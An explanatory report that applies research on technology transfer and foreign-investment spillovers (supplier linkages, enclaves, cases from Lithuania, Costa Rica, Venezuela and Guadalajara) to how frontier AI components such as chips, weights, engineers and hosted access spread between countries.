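# Lessons from technology transfer policy for the international spread of frontier AI

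## What is technology transfer, and what could be transferred with frontier AI?

Technology transfer is the movement of the knowledge needed to make, run or improve a technology from one organisation or country to another. A draft United Nations code of conduct describes it as the transfer of "systematic knowledge" for manufacturing a product, applying a process or rendering a service. Poorer countries have sought it for decades, mostly by attracting foreign companies, and richer ones have sometimes tried to prevent it. The same questions now arise over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at any given time, which only a few companies can build.

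A technology can cross a border without much of the knowledge behind it. With gas turbines, for example, use means drawing electricity from a turbine that a foreign company installed, runs and repairs. A country reaches operation when its own engineers run the turbine, diagnose faults and replace worn blades. Production means building turbines to an existing design, and innovation means designing the next model. Each stage requires knowledge that the previous one does not supply, so a technician can replace blades for years without learning how to cast them.

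The same steps apply to AI. Asking a chatbot a question is use. Operation means running a model on computers that the country controls, and perhaps fine-tuning it (training an existing model a little further on local data). Production is training a model from scratch by methods that others have already worked out, and innovation is advancing the frontier. The steps are harder to separate than with turbines, since fine-tuning is already a small act of production, but a high rate of use is still poor evidence that a country could build the models it uses. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, the highest rate in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United States came 21st, at 31.3 per cent. Yet American and Chinese companies developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise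 of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

South Korea is an example of a country producing its own model. With government funding, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch. CNAS reports that the main training run took about 73 days on up to 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The model has 519 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training and shape a model's output. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about two-thirds of national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus,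 a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the result did better than a model from the American company Meta. Meanwhile, the cost of training at the frontier is growing two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, according to an estimate cited in Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Three kinds of knowledge

Some of these steps are much harder than others, partly because of where the knowledge is held. *The Battle over Knowledge* (Alfaro, Chen and Javorcik, 2026), a review of research on multinational companies, distinguishes codified, tacit and organisational knowledge.

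Codified knowledge is contained in documents and goods, such as blueprints, datasets, publications and equipment. It is the easiest kind to transfer, because people can ship or send it, and the easiest for a government to monitor, at least when it takes the form of a machine that has to pass through customs. But it is hard to control because it is easy to copy, and a country that cannot buy one version may find or make another. Alfaro and colleagues conclude that denying access can work when there are few suppliers and the target cannot develop substitutes.

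Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience and often can't write down. An engineer may recognise from a machine's sound that something is wrong without being able to explain how, and a colleague learns to do the same by working alongside them for months. Tacit knowledge is also hard to sell, because the seller can hardly prove its worth without giving some of it away. Alfaro and colleagues report that when foreign owners sold plants they had acquired, the productivity gains from the acquisition reversed, which suggests that much depends on continuing contact. Governments struggle to control tacit knowledge because border officials can't inspect what people remember. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip development at Chinese facilities without a licence. Rules like this miss some of the transfers they target and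 also deter people from legitimate research.

Organisational knowledge sits in a firm's routines, its way of coordinating work and its relations with suppliers. No single employee holds all of it, so an outsider who wants it usually has to buy the firm or form a partnership with it. Governments that want to prevent such transfers therefore screen these deals. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States does this screening and has concentrated on Chinese buyers. From 2010 to 2024, China's share of the committee's cases was 14 to 60 times its share of foreign investment in the country, while the ratio for allied countries was between 1.1 and 1.9.

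A single factory usually involves all three kinds: the machines, the training of the people who run them, and the system that gets parts to the line on time.

### How knowledge travels with companies

According to figures that Alfaro and colleagues cite, multinationals account for about 90 per cent of the world's private spending on research and development. Much of the vocabulary of technology transfer therefore comes from the study of how companies operate abroad.

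In foreign direct investment (FDI), a foreign firm owns, and has a say in running, a business in the host country, as when a carmaker builds and manages a plant abroad. In a joint venture, the foreign firm shares ownership with a local one, as many foreign carmakers did in China, where the government made it a condition of producing there. In licensing, one firm pays another for the right to use a patent, design or process, with no ownership involved. Japanese companies did this under the direction of their trade ministry after the Second World War.

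All of these are exchanges that both sides knowingly agree to. A spillover is an improvement in local firms' abilities that comes from a foreign firm's presence and for which the foreign firm is not paid. For instance, Lithuanian companies that supplied foreign-owned factories became more productive. A linkage is a buying or selling relationship between a foreign firm and local ones, and a linkage to local suppliers, as in Lithuania, is a backward linkage. Without linkages, a foreign operation may be an enclave, which buys little from the surrounding economy and leaves local firms with little to learn from. An example would be an oilfield whose owner flies in the crews and spare parts and pipes the crude straight to a tanker.

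Formal ownership does not necessarily give a country access to a technology or the ability to scrutinise it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's national AI projects with the history of Middle Eastern oil. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing states more ownership and control on paper, but those states still had limited ability to access or scrutinise the companies' operations. Part of what they lacked was absorptive capacity, which is the skills, research and organisation that let a recipient understand and use outside knowledge. If two machine shops receive the same blueprint, only the one with engineers who can read, test and correct it will end up with a product.

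### What makes up a frontier AI capability

Published lists of what a country needs for AI overlap a good deal. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists chips, computing facilities, networking and energy, then models and data, then applications. It also includes talent, capital and research. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* begins its list with minerals and concludes that almost no country could control everything on it.

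Seven components of frontier AI matter most for technology transfer, including model weights and hosted access. A model's weights are its parameters, and anyone who holds them can run and modify the model. Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its developer keeps the weights. Alfaro and colleagues class openly released weights, training algorithms and published research as codified knowledge. The other entries in the table extend their scheme to AI by inference.

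| Component | Knowledge it carries | What it gives the holder by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Codified, but sealed inside the product | Processing power, with no ability to design or make chips |
| Data centres and power | Codified in the equipment; tacit and organisational in the staff who run it | Somewhere to run or train models |
| Weights | Codified | The ability to run and modify one model |
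| Training methods | Codified in papers and code; tacit in the researchers who use them | A recipe, of little use without chips, data and skill |
| Data | Codified in the datasets; tacit in choosing and cleaning them | Material for training or fine-tuning |
| Engineers | Tacit; organisational when a whole team moves together | Judgement about what to try and how to fix it |
| Hosted access | Little beyond the model's answers | Use, for as long as the developer and its government allow it |

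An advanced AI chip is the component most like the turbine in the first example. It embodies an enormous amount of knowledge, but the buyer can use it without acquiring any of that knowledge. A recipient can learn more from a model's weights. Anyone may download the weights of open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and South Korea's A.X K1, and a capable recipient can run such a model, alter it and study its behaviour. The download leaves out most of the experience gained in developing the model, such as which training runs failed and why.

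That experience moves with people, and fewer of them are moving to the United States, the country that has gained most from them. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone, according to Stanford University figures that Woodward and Rogoyski quote. The figures count only arrivals, so they do not show where the others went or what they took with them.

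Hosted access is at the other extreme. It is cheap and immediate, and the developer keeps its weights and methods, although outsiders can train their own models on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Users can also lose access if the developer or its government withdraws it, which would not affect a ministry running downloaded weights on its own machines. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

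Government purchases and export offers cover these components unevenly. Of the 184 national projects in the CNAS index, 59 per cent involve infrastructure such as data centres, 32 per cent involve models and 9 per cent involve data. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, has invited companies to assemble "full-stack" AI packages for foreign markets. The layers it lists are hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, but not engineers or training methods. A sale may well include some staff training, but a country could buy every item on the list and still depend on the seller for the next version.

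### Host, firm and home government

Whether that is a problem depends on what each party wants. Host governments want capability, but they differ over how much. CNAS finds that their motives include security, economic growth, culture and autonomy, which require different levels of capability. A government that wants its confidential files handled at home needs to be able to operate a model. One that fears losing its foreign supplier altogether has a reason to pay for the ability to produce models, even inferior ones.

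A firm wants to sell its product while keeping secret the knowledge that makes it worth buying, and these aims conflict when a host country requires the firm to share technology in return for market access. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American multinationals form joint ventures in China for market access and cheaper labour, and that these ventures pass knowledge to local firms that later compete with them. The multinationals consider this future competition when deciding what to share, but they have much less reason to consider the harm to other American companies. *Did US Multinationals Transfer Too Much Technology to China?* (Choi and Shin, 2025) quotes a description of the result, in which "one American company gets to win" and does not mind if its American competitors lose, while all the Chinese companies gain.

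The home government may also worry about what Alfaro and colleagues call a geopolitical externality, a spillover of knowledge across borders that strengthens a rival state. It is an externality because the investing firm doesn't take the harm into account and market prices don't reflect it. This harm can occur without an economic loss. Alfaro and colleagues cite an estimate that China's rapid productivity growth reduced America's share of world output but left Americans better off, through lower prices. A government concerned with power may mind the smaller share more than it values the lower prices.

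Economists disagree about when the worry is justified. Alfaro and colleagues argue that spillovers become dangerous as the recipient nears the technological frontier and turns from a complementary economy into a rival. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) reach a different result from a model in which two countries divide their resources between arms and ordinary production. In that model, the leader has an incentive to block a transfer when output is insecure and the laggard is far behind and has a relatively limited capacity to absorb new technology. This result is theoretical and has not been tested against what governments have gained by blocking transfers, but it gives reason to doubt that a leader can always safely share technology with a country far behind it.

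The concept can also be abused. Up to 2016 the United States adopted fewer than 40 policies aimed at China in any two-year period. In 2023 and 2024 it adopted 526, about 30 per cent of them on national security or geopolitical grounds. Alfaro and colleagues point out that domestic firms facing foreign competition have a strong incentive to present commercial grievances as strategic ones.

The American government is both promoting and restricting the transfer of AI. The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic while it was still accepting proposals for its export packages. Companies had submitted 78 applications when the call closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and the winners may receive help with financing and faster review of their export licences. Woodward and Rogoyski warn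 that China's government could also restrict future generations of its companies' models, which would expose the countries that now treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American restrictions.

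## When does foreign investment make local firms more capable?

Governments spend heavily to attract foreign firms, offering tax holidays, building roads and power lines to industrial sites, and setting up special economic zones. The number of zones rose from 76 in 1986 to more than 4,500 in 2018, according to United Nations figures quoted in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains* (Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez, 2022), a study of Costa Rica. Governments hope partly for jobs and capital, but the usual argument for a subsidy rests on spillovers. If a foreign firm makes local firms better and earns nothing for it, the foreign firm will invest less than would be good for the host country. Economists have tried to measure these gains since the 1970s. They find them fairly regularly among local firms that sell to foreign ones. The results for local firms that compete with foreign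 ones are mixed, and in several developing countries those firms became less productive.

### How knowledge gets out of a foreign firm

A foreign factory may teach its local suppliers directly, or it may just set higher standards for quality and delivery than local buyers do and leave suppliers to work out how to meet them. Its orders may also be large enough to spread the cost of a new machine. Javorcik (2004), in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, describes a Czech company that made aluminium castings for the car industry. After it won its first contract with a multinational, the customer's staff came for two days every month to work on quality control. The Czech company then applied what it had learned to production lines that served other customers, a spillover that reduced defects.

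Workers can take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Studies of Norway and Brazil that Alfaro and colleagues review found gains in productivity and wages at domestic firms that employed people who had worked at a multinational. In Ghana, firms whose owners had worked for a multinational in the same industry just before starting them were more productive than other domestic firms, according to *Productivity spillovers associated with FDI mostly benefit the supplying industries*, an overview from CEPR, a European network of economists. Some of this advantage may not come from learning, since multinationals may have hired more capable people in the first place.

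Workers also have to leave multinationals for their skills to reach local firms, and multinationals give them reasons to stay. Harrison (1994) reports in *Multinationals in economic development* that multinationals in Mexico and Venezuela paid as much as 30 per cent more than domestic firms. Harrison advised governments to make it easier to hire and dismiss workers, so that more of them would move to local firms, but advised multinationals to keep paying the premium because it discouraged workers from leaving. In *Wages and Foreign Ownership*, Aitken, Harrison and Lipsey found that foreign investment went with higher wages at domestic firms in the United States but not in Mexico or Venezuela, where the wage gap between foreign and domestic firms was large, as one would expect if few workers there were taking their skills to local employers.

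Local firms can also learn by watching. After one Korean company began exporting garments from Bangladesh, hundreds of new Bangladeshi producers followed it into foreign markets. Harrison reports that among 2,113 Mexican factories between 1986 and 1990, domestic firms near multinational exporters were likewise much more likely to export than firms elsewhere. Much of what local firms learned was probably about foreign customers and distribution, which multinationals find hard to hide.

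Competition differs from the other channels because a foreign rival can affect local firms without teaching them anything. It may push them to cut waste or look for better methods, but it may also take so many of their customers that they get worse.

### Why teach a supplier and not a rival?

A foreign carmaker that helps a local seat maker gets better or cheaper seats, but if it helps a local carmaker, it loses sales. So it has much more reason to guard its methods from competitors than from suppliers. It can keep them from competitors with patents, secrecy and high wages, or by setting up where local firms are too weak to copy it.

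Survey evidence partly supports this. Javorcik cites World Bank figures showing that 82 per cent of the multinationals interviewed in neighbouring Latvia had at least one local supplier, and that a third of the Latvian firms that supplied multinationals had received help from them. Among Latvian firms generally, 41 per cent reported that foreign entry had increased competition in their industry and 29 per cent that they had lost market share. But 14 per cent had learned about new technologies from foreign firms in their own sector, so some knowledge does reach competitors.

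Multinationals often expect something in return for teaching their suppliers. In Costa Rica, Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues surveyed 58 multinationals and 106 of their domestic suppliers. Of the multinationals, 69 per cent said they supported new suppliers, for instance by sharing blueprints or advising on upgrades in person, but only 44 per cent of suppliers said they had received such help. More than two-thirds of the suppliers who had received help said the buyer expected better quality at the same price or a lower price in return. Suppliers bore most of the cost of adapting, and most of those interviewed in person had at some point sold to a multinational at a loss.

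The buyer can't easily stop a supplier from using its new skills elsewhere, including for the buyer's competitors. Knowledge that a foreign firm would never give a rival can therefore reach it through a supplier that serves them both, such as a button or fabric maker. Local garment makers in Bangladesh benefited in this way. Alfaro and colleagues report that sharing suppliers with foreign firms accounted for about a quarter of the growth in local firms' product range and a third of their productivity gains.

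### Measuring exposure to foreign customers

Until recently, economists could rarely see which local firms sold to which foreign ones. They worked instead with whole industries, and asked how far each industry's customers were in foreign hands. The standard measure, which Javorcik used, is

Eⱼ = Σₖ sⱼₖ × Fₖ

Here Eⱼ is the exposure of industry j, sⱼₖ is the share of its output that it sells to customer industry k, and Fₖ is the foreign share of that customer industry. The sum covers all customer industries other than j and leaves out sales to final consumers. The foreign share is the average percentage of foreign ownership across an industry's firms, weighted by their output. If foreigners own 80 per cent of a factory that makes three-quarters of a country's cars, and all the other carmakers are locally owned, the foreign share of the car industry is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

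Suppose that the plastics industry sells to three others:

| Customer industry | Share of plastics output it buys | Foreign share of the industry | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Furniture | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.18 |

The exposure of plastics makers is 18 per cent. If foreign investors bought half of the furniture industry, it would rise to 43 per cent. This would happen even if no plastics maker changed what it did or met a foreign customer, because exposure measures only the opportunity for contact.

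Javorcik calculated exposure for Lithuanian manufacturing from 1996 to 2000, when foreign investment was arriving quickly and the average rose from 3.6 to 8.1 per cent. Her data came from a government survey that covered between 1,918 and 2,711 manufacturers a year. She tested whether firms got more output from the same labour, materials and capital as their industry's exposure grew. She looked at changes over time to remove any lasting advantage a firm had from the start. She also allowed for growth in demand, because bigger orders can lower a supplier's unit costs even if it learns nothing.

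A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure (4 percentage points) was associated with a 15 per cent rise in the output of each domestic firm in the supplying industry. She found no robust effect on domestic firms that were in the same industry as the foreign firms or bought from them.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the supplier effect than for its size. Exposure had a positive and statistically significant effect in all twelve of Javorcik's main estimates, but the 15 per cent figure comes from the least certain of them. Average exposure rose by 4.5 points over the period, so taken literally, the figure implies that foreign customers raised a typical manufacturer's output by about a sixth in four years, with no extra inputs. That would be a large gain even for Lithuania, which had almost as many researchers per head as South Korea.

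Ownership mattered too. Javorcik found gains among the suppliers of projects owned jointly by foreign and local investors, but no clear gains among the suppliers of wholly foreign-owned projects. This is probably because a local partner already knows the local suppliers. In Latvia, more than half of the partly foreign-owned firms bought their inputs locally, compared with 9 per cent of the wholly foreign-owned firms. Whether the foreign investor held a majority or a minority of the shares made no significant difference.

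### Following individual suppliers in Costa Rica

Costa Rica has much more detailed data, because firms there must report to the tax authorities every supplier and customer they trade with for more than about 4,200 dollars a year. Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues used these records to find 3,697 domestic firms that first sold to a multinational between 2010 and 2015. These firms had 17 workers on average, and the multinationals had 481. In the first year, sales to the new customer averaged 62,400 dollars, about a fifth of the supplier's total sales.

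The economists compared each new supplier with firms in its province and narrow line of business that had started selling to multinationals earlier or had not yet done so. Before their first sale to a multinational, the new suppliers had not been growing faster than the others. Four years after it, they had 26 per cent more workers, their total sales were a third higher, and their productivity was 4 to 9 per cent higher, depending on the estimation method.

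Suppliers' sales to customers other than their first multinational buyer fell by 19 per cent in the first year, apparently because the suppliers had no spare capacity and served the new buyer first. Four years on, these sales were 20 per cent above their starting level, and most of the growth came from new customers. This is better evidence of learning than the growth in total sales, which includes whatever the first multinational bought. Reputation probably played a part as well, since 78 per cent of the suppliers surveyed found it easier to sell to other multinationals after the first.

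To check whether any big customer would have had the same effect, the economists looked at firms that had made a first sale to the government, a large domestic company or a domestic exporter. Those firms improved less, and by the third year they were back where they had started.

Multinationals may choose suppliers that are about to do well anyway. To check this, the economists used a government matchmaking scheme that scores local firms and sends multinationals a shortlist, and compared the firms that won a contract with the runners-up. The comparison covered only 31 deals, but its results agreed with the main ones. The main results also held when the economists dropped every supplier that had recently hired a new manager or someone from a multinational, since that person might have brought in both the contract and the improvement. They can't rule out every hidden advantage of this kind.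 An earlier study of Czech suppliers, which CEPR describes, found signs that stronger firms were more likely to win foreign customers and that they then learned from them.

Only suppliers whose first deal was larger than the median gained, and manufacturers gained about twice as much as firms in services or retail. Suppliers also gained more from smaller foreign affiliates than from larger ones, possibly because a very large buyer can always find another supplier.

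Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues also used the Costa Rican records to test the industry-level measure, and found that it predicted less than 1 per cent of the actual links between local firms and multinationals. When they used it to estimate the effect on productivity, they found nothing significant, although they found a clear gain when they used the actual links. This may be why industry-level studies disagree so much. The Costa Rican range of 4 to 9 per cent is also a better guide to the size of the benefit than Lithuania's 15 per cent, because it applies to firms that supplied a multinational, while Lithuania's figure applies to every firm in an industry, whether or not it had a foreign customer.

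### Competitors in the same industry

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Venezuela. Aitken and Harrison (1999), in *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?*, used records of more than 4,000 factories a year between 1976 and 1989. When the foreign share of an industry rose from zero to 10 per cent, the productivity of domestic factories in that industry fell by as much as 2.67 per cent, and their output fell by more than 12 per cent.

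Aitken and Harrison argue that local factories became less productive because foreign firms took their customers. In an invented example, a local factory has fixed costs of 1,000 dollars a day and spends 10 dollars on labour and materials for each item. If it makes 100 items a day, each costs 20 dollars. When a foreign competitor arrives, the factory copies its methods and cuts the 10 dollars to 9. But it also loses half its customers, so the 1,000 dollars is spread over only 50 items and each now costs 29 dollars. The factory looks much less productive even though its methods have improved. In Venezuela the damage fell mainly on factories with fewer than 50 workers, and it did not fade over the four years for which the changes could be tracked.

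Earlier studies had mostly found that foreign investment helped competitors. Aitken and Harrison could reproduce that result by leaving out their controls for differences between industries, which changed the effect of 10 extra percentage points of foreign ownership from a loss of 2.67 per cent to a gain of 0.58 per cent. Foreign investors had gone into industries that were already productive, so without those controls the industries' existing strengths looked like effects of the investment. Factories with foreign owners were also more productive, but among the larger ones the advantage disappeared when Aitken and Harrison compared each factory with its own past, because the investors had bought factories that were already good.

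Venezuela may not be a fair test of what to expect elsewhere. The economist Theodore Moran, cited by CEPR, objected that the government forced foreign firms into joint ventures and forbade them to keep trade secrets from their partners, which gave them little reason to bring their best technology. The country also protected its industry from imports, so local producers had faced little competition before the foreign firms arrived. But Aitken and Harrison found the same pattern in Indonesia, though the harm to competitors there was much smaller.

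A more recent case is China, which opened some industries to foreign investors more than others when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Investors tend to choose strong industries, which makes the effect of their investment hard to isolate. Lu, Tao and Zhu (2017), whose work Alfaro and colleagues review, addressed this problem by using the uneven opening, since the rule change led to part of the investment. They found that foreign investment reduced the productivity of domestic firms in the same industry. This average can hide exceptions, and Chinese carmakers with foreign joint-venture partners did pick up some of their partners' strengths.

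In the United States, by contrast, Keller and Yeaple (2009) estimated that spillovers from foreign firms to American ones in the same industry accounted for about 14 per cent of the productivity growth of American manufacturers between 1987 and 1996, according to Alfaro and colleagues. The gains were largest in industries that relied heavily on advanced technology. Research on Britain also found gains. The contrast is likely because American and British firms were already nearly as skilled as their foreign competitors, so they could use what they saw and were less likely to lose business to them. Harrison found that foreign subsidiaries in Morocco and Venezuela did no local research, seldom put local people in senior jobs and gave little work to local subcontractors, so local firms had fewer chances to learn from them.

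These findings don't contradict the results from Lithuania and Costa Rica, because a foreign factory can improve the firms that sell to it while taking business from the firms that compete with it. A country's overall gain depends on how many suppliers and competitors it has. In Venezuela, Aitken and Harrison added the benefits to factories with foreign owners to the losses of their competitors, and found a net effect between a small loss and almost zero. They didn't count suppliers in other industries, where Javorcik later found the gains.

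### What a rise in productivity can consist of

An industry can become more productive even if none of its firms improves. Suppose four local firms of equal size make 60, 80, 100 and 120 items per worker, an average of 90. If a foreign firm enters and the weakest local firm closes, the local average rises to 100 with no change at the other three. According to Alfaro and colleagues, Alfaro and Chen (2018) found that this kind of selection accounted for most of the gain in industries that multinationals entered, and spillovers for the smaller part. The country may still be better off if the closed firm's workers and capital are used more productively elsewhere. But a government that wants its own firms to master a technology should look at whether the surviving firms improve.

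Wal-Mart's arrival in Mexico drove high-cost makers of soap and detergent out of business, CEPR reports, while the survivors reached a larger market and introduced more new products. In Romania, a 10 per cent increase in the number of foreign chains' shops was associated with a 2.4 to 2.6 per cent rise in the productivity of supplying industries. That rise also came partly from improvement within firms and partly from business moving between them.

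Prices can also distort productivity estimates. Most studies calculate output from sales revenue, because statistical offices seldom record how many items a firm sold. A firm that raises its prices then looks more productive, and one that cuts them looks less so. The Costa Rican study has this weakness, though higher prices probably don't explain the gain it found. The researchers estimated that suppliers' profit margins had stayed level or fallen, and their surveys point to constant or lower prices. They concede that they can't rule out higher prices without records of prices and quantities.

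Bircan (2019) found that factories in Turkey bought by foreign investors cut their prices, and that domestic factories in the same industry responded by cutting theirs and making more from the same inputs. Foreign firms accounted for just over 10 per cent of the average domestic factory's improvement, measured in physical output. The effect on revenue was too small to distinguish from zero, because the lower prices hid most of the improvement. Some of the studies that found no benefit to competitors may have missed learning for the same reason.

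Reviews of the literature find clearer benefits for foreign firms' local suppliers than for their local competitors. Görg and Greenaway (2004) found the evidence on competitors mixed. Havránek and Irsova (2011), according to CEPR, gathered 3,626 estimates of the effects between industries, nearly all based on industry-level measures like Javorcik's. Journals tended to publish the larger estimates, while flaws in method tended to make estimates too small. After correcting for both, they concluded that the average benefit to suppliers was large enough to matter and that the effect on firms buying from foreign ones was close to zero.

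They also found that suppliers benefited more in countries open to trade and when the investor had only a slight technological lead over local firms. Suppliers benefited more, too, when the investor came from far away, perhaps because bringing parts from its home country is then expensive.

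## Why do some foreign investments remain enclaves?

Foreign firms can teach local suppliers only if they use them, and many use hardly any. After twenty-five years of foreign investment along Mexico's northern border, the export factories there provided jobs but almost no business for Mexican firms. Mexican materials amounted to less than 2 per cent of the factories' value added, according to a 1994 study that Zarsky and Gallagher cite in *FDI Spillovers and Sustainable Industrial Development* (2008).

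### What makes a plant buy locally

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1958 that one industry can help another to develop by making production easier for it. A brewery, for example, needs bottles, which are expensive to import because they are bulky and break easily. A glass furnace is profitable only at high volume, but if the brewery's orders are large enough for someone to build a furnace, a nearby sauce maker can buy cheap bottles too. Memory chips also need high volumes, but they are cheap to ship by air, so a computer assembler has no reason to wait for a local chipmaker.

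*Multinationals, Linkages, and Economic Development* (Rodriguez-Clare, 1996) models this idea mathematically. A foreign plant hires workers who might otherwise have worked for local firms, which have suppliers of their own. The plant is more likely to help the host country if its product needs many inputs, and if the host already makes nearly as wide a variety of inputs as the investor's home country. It also helps if communication with headquarters is expensive, because the plant then has to find specialised services nearby. (By this logic, cheap video calls have made enclaves more likely than they were in 1996.) Under the opposite conditions, the plant can leave the host worse off.

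So the useful comparison is between what the plant buys locally for each worker and what the workers' previous employers bought. If N workers leave domestic firms for the foreign plant, the change in demand for local inputs is

ΔD = N × (L_f − L_d)

where L_f is the value of local inputs that the foreign plant buys per worker, and L_d is the same figure for the domestic firms. If the plant hires people who had no work, other firms lose nothing and any local purchase is a gain.

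Researchers had usually looked at the share of inputs that a plant buys locally, which can mislead. *Multinationals and Linkages* (Alfaro and Rodríguez-Clare, 2004) compares this share with the amount of local inputs bought per worker, using factory records from Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Venezuela. In all four countries, foreign firms bought a smaller share of their inputs locally than domestic firms did. But they also used more inputs per worker, so in Brazil, Chile and Venezuela they bought more local inputs per worker than domestic firms, while in Mexico there was no significant difference. The per-worker figures are an upper limit on the benefit, since they include inputs such as memory chips that the plant could just as easily have imported. A national average can also hide an enclave in one city or industry.

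### A short test for an enclave

Knowledge can also leave a plant with its workers, so a test for an enclave should cover how much the plant buys locally, how skilled its local jobs are, whether its staff move on to local firms, and whether local managers make any of the important decisions. The same test applies to a data centre.

Two hypothetical plants cost the same to build and employ the same number of people. Plant A imports nearly all its inputs, while Plant B buys a third of them locally. All the workers came from domestic firms that had bought $15,000 of local inputs per worker.

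| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | 200 million dollars | 200 million dollars |
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inputs used each year | 150 million dollars | 150 million dollars |
| Inputs bought locally each year | 6 million dollars (4 per cent) | 50 million dollars (a third) |
| Local inputs per worker | 6,000 dollars | 50,000 dollars |
| Change in yearly demand for local inputs | Down 9 million dollars | Up 35 million dollars |

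Plant A's local purchases are mostly boxes, cleaning and haulage. Its workers repeat a few steps set by engineers abroad, and headquarters chooses the products and suppliers. Plant B employs local engineers who work with suppliers to fix faults, and some later join those suppliers or start their own firms.

If both plants close after ten years, losing Plant B will hurt more at first, because its suppliers will lose $50 million in yearly sales, compared with $6 million for Plant A's. But Plant B's suppliers will still have their machines and skills, and may have found other customers, as the suppliers in the Costa Rican study did. Plant A will leave behind only its building and whatever its workers saved.

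A plant that buys a small share of its inputs locally can still increase total spending on local inputs. If Plant A used 500 million dollars of inputs a year, its 4 per cent local share would come to 20 million dollars, more than the 15 million that its workers' previous employers had spent.

### Electronics in Guadalajara

Guadalajara, Mexico's second-largest city, had a real chance of becoming something like Plant B. Mexico had protected its industry from the 1940s to the 1980s, and by the early 1990s nearly fifty local firms in the city were making electronics, including computers of their own design. An older survey, *Maquiladoras and Their Transaction Patterns*, reports that export factories in Mexico's interior, where Guadalajara lies, bought a much larger share of their inputs in Mexico than those on the border did.

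After the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, American companies such as Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Lucent arrived or expanded in Guadalajara, Mexico. By 2000 foreign investment in the city's electronics sector had grown fivefold and exports fourfold. Zarsky and Gallagher, who also wrote a book about the city, *The Enclave Economy*, interviewed company managers, officials and campaign groups and found that local firms had gained almost nothing.

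The big brands had stopped making most of their own products and were handing the work to contract manufacturers, which assemble goods for other companies. They invited American contract manufacturers such as Flextronics and Jabil Circuit to set up next door rather than hiring the Mexican firms that already did this work. The American firms brought their global supply networks with them. Mexican assemblers had bought up to 18 per cent of their inputs from local suppliers, while the foreign ones imported more than 95 per cent of their components and bought mainly cardboard boxes, shipping labels, cables and waste disposal locally.

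The jobs also taught little. Workers did standard, repetitive tasks, usually on temporary contracts of about six months, and got no training after the first stage. Lucent was an exception, at least in its dealings with suppliers, because it founded an association of the large companies to develop local firms. But its factory, which had employed 12,000 people at its peak, closed after the technology crash of the early 2000s.

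Between 1985 and 1997 the number of Mexican-owned electronics firms in the city fell by 71 per cent, and 13 of the remaining 25 had closed by 2005. Foreign investment can't have caused all of this decline. If the counts are comparable, there were about 86 local firms in 1985 and about 50 in the early 1990s, so more than half of the fall up to 1997 happened before the boom.

Government policy also worked against local firms. Companies could import parts duty-free if they exported more than 65 per cent of the finished product, and an overvalued peso made foreign parts cheaper still. Credit to Mexican firms fell by almost 84 per cent between 1994 and 2003. Local assemblers would have had to expand a great deal to win contracts from the big brands, and most couldn't borrow the money, while foreign firms could get it from their parent companies or world markets.

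When demand collapsed in 2001 and China joined the World Trade Organization, the brands moved production to Asia, where wages were lower and, in China's case, local suppliers were plentiful. Exports from Guadalajara fell by 60 per cent and foreign investment by 123 per cent, meaning more money left than arrived. Zarsky and Gallagher put the job losses at 60,000, but their earlier *Multinationals and the "Maquila Mindset" in Mexico's Silicon Valley* (2007) gives 20,000. The lower figure fits better with their count of assembly jobs, which fell from 47,000 before the crisis to 41,000 in 2006.

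The foreign plants brought jobs to Guadalajara and, after 2003, somewhat more skilled work on products such as communication switches. But they still imported their inputs and exported their output, and few Mexican electronics firms were left to learn from them.

### Intel in Costa Rica

Intel began operating in Costa Rica in 1997. Its plant there assembled and tested chips, packaging silicon that another factory had already processed and checking that it worked. By 2000 microchips made up 36 per cent of the country's exports, according to *Intel restarting assembly operations in Costa Rica, investing $350 million* (The Tico Times, 2020). That figure overstates Intel's contribution to the local economy, because the value of the exported chips included the value of the imported silicon.

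Intel did bring other benefits. *Intel*, an early study of the investment by Larrain, Lopez-Calva and Rodriguez-Clare (2000), described gains from training and a signalling effect, in which other foreign companies came to Costa Rica partly because Intel had, though it acknowledged that some of its evidence was more qualitative than quantitative. Paus and Gallagher, in *The Missing Links between Foreign Investment and Development*, concluded that neither Costa Rica nor Mexico had reaped lasting benefits from high-tech investment. They blamed market failures, government inaction and changes in the multinationals' strategies. The later study of Costa Rican suppliers found clear gains, which suggests that their conclusion was too pessimistic for the country as a whole. But that study covered all multinationals, and suppliers gained less from the largest ones.

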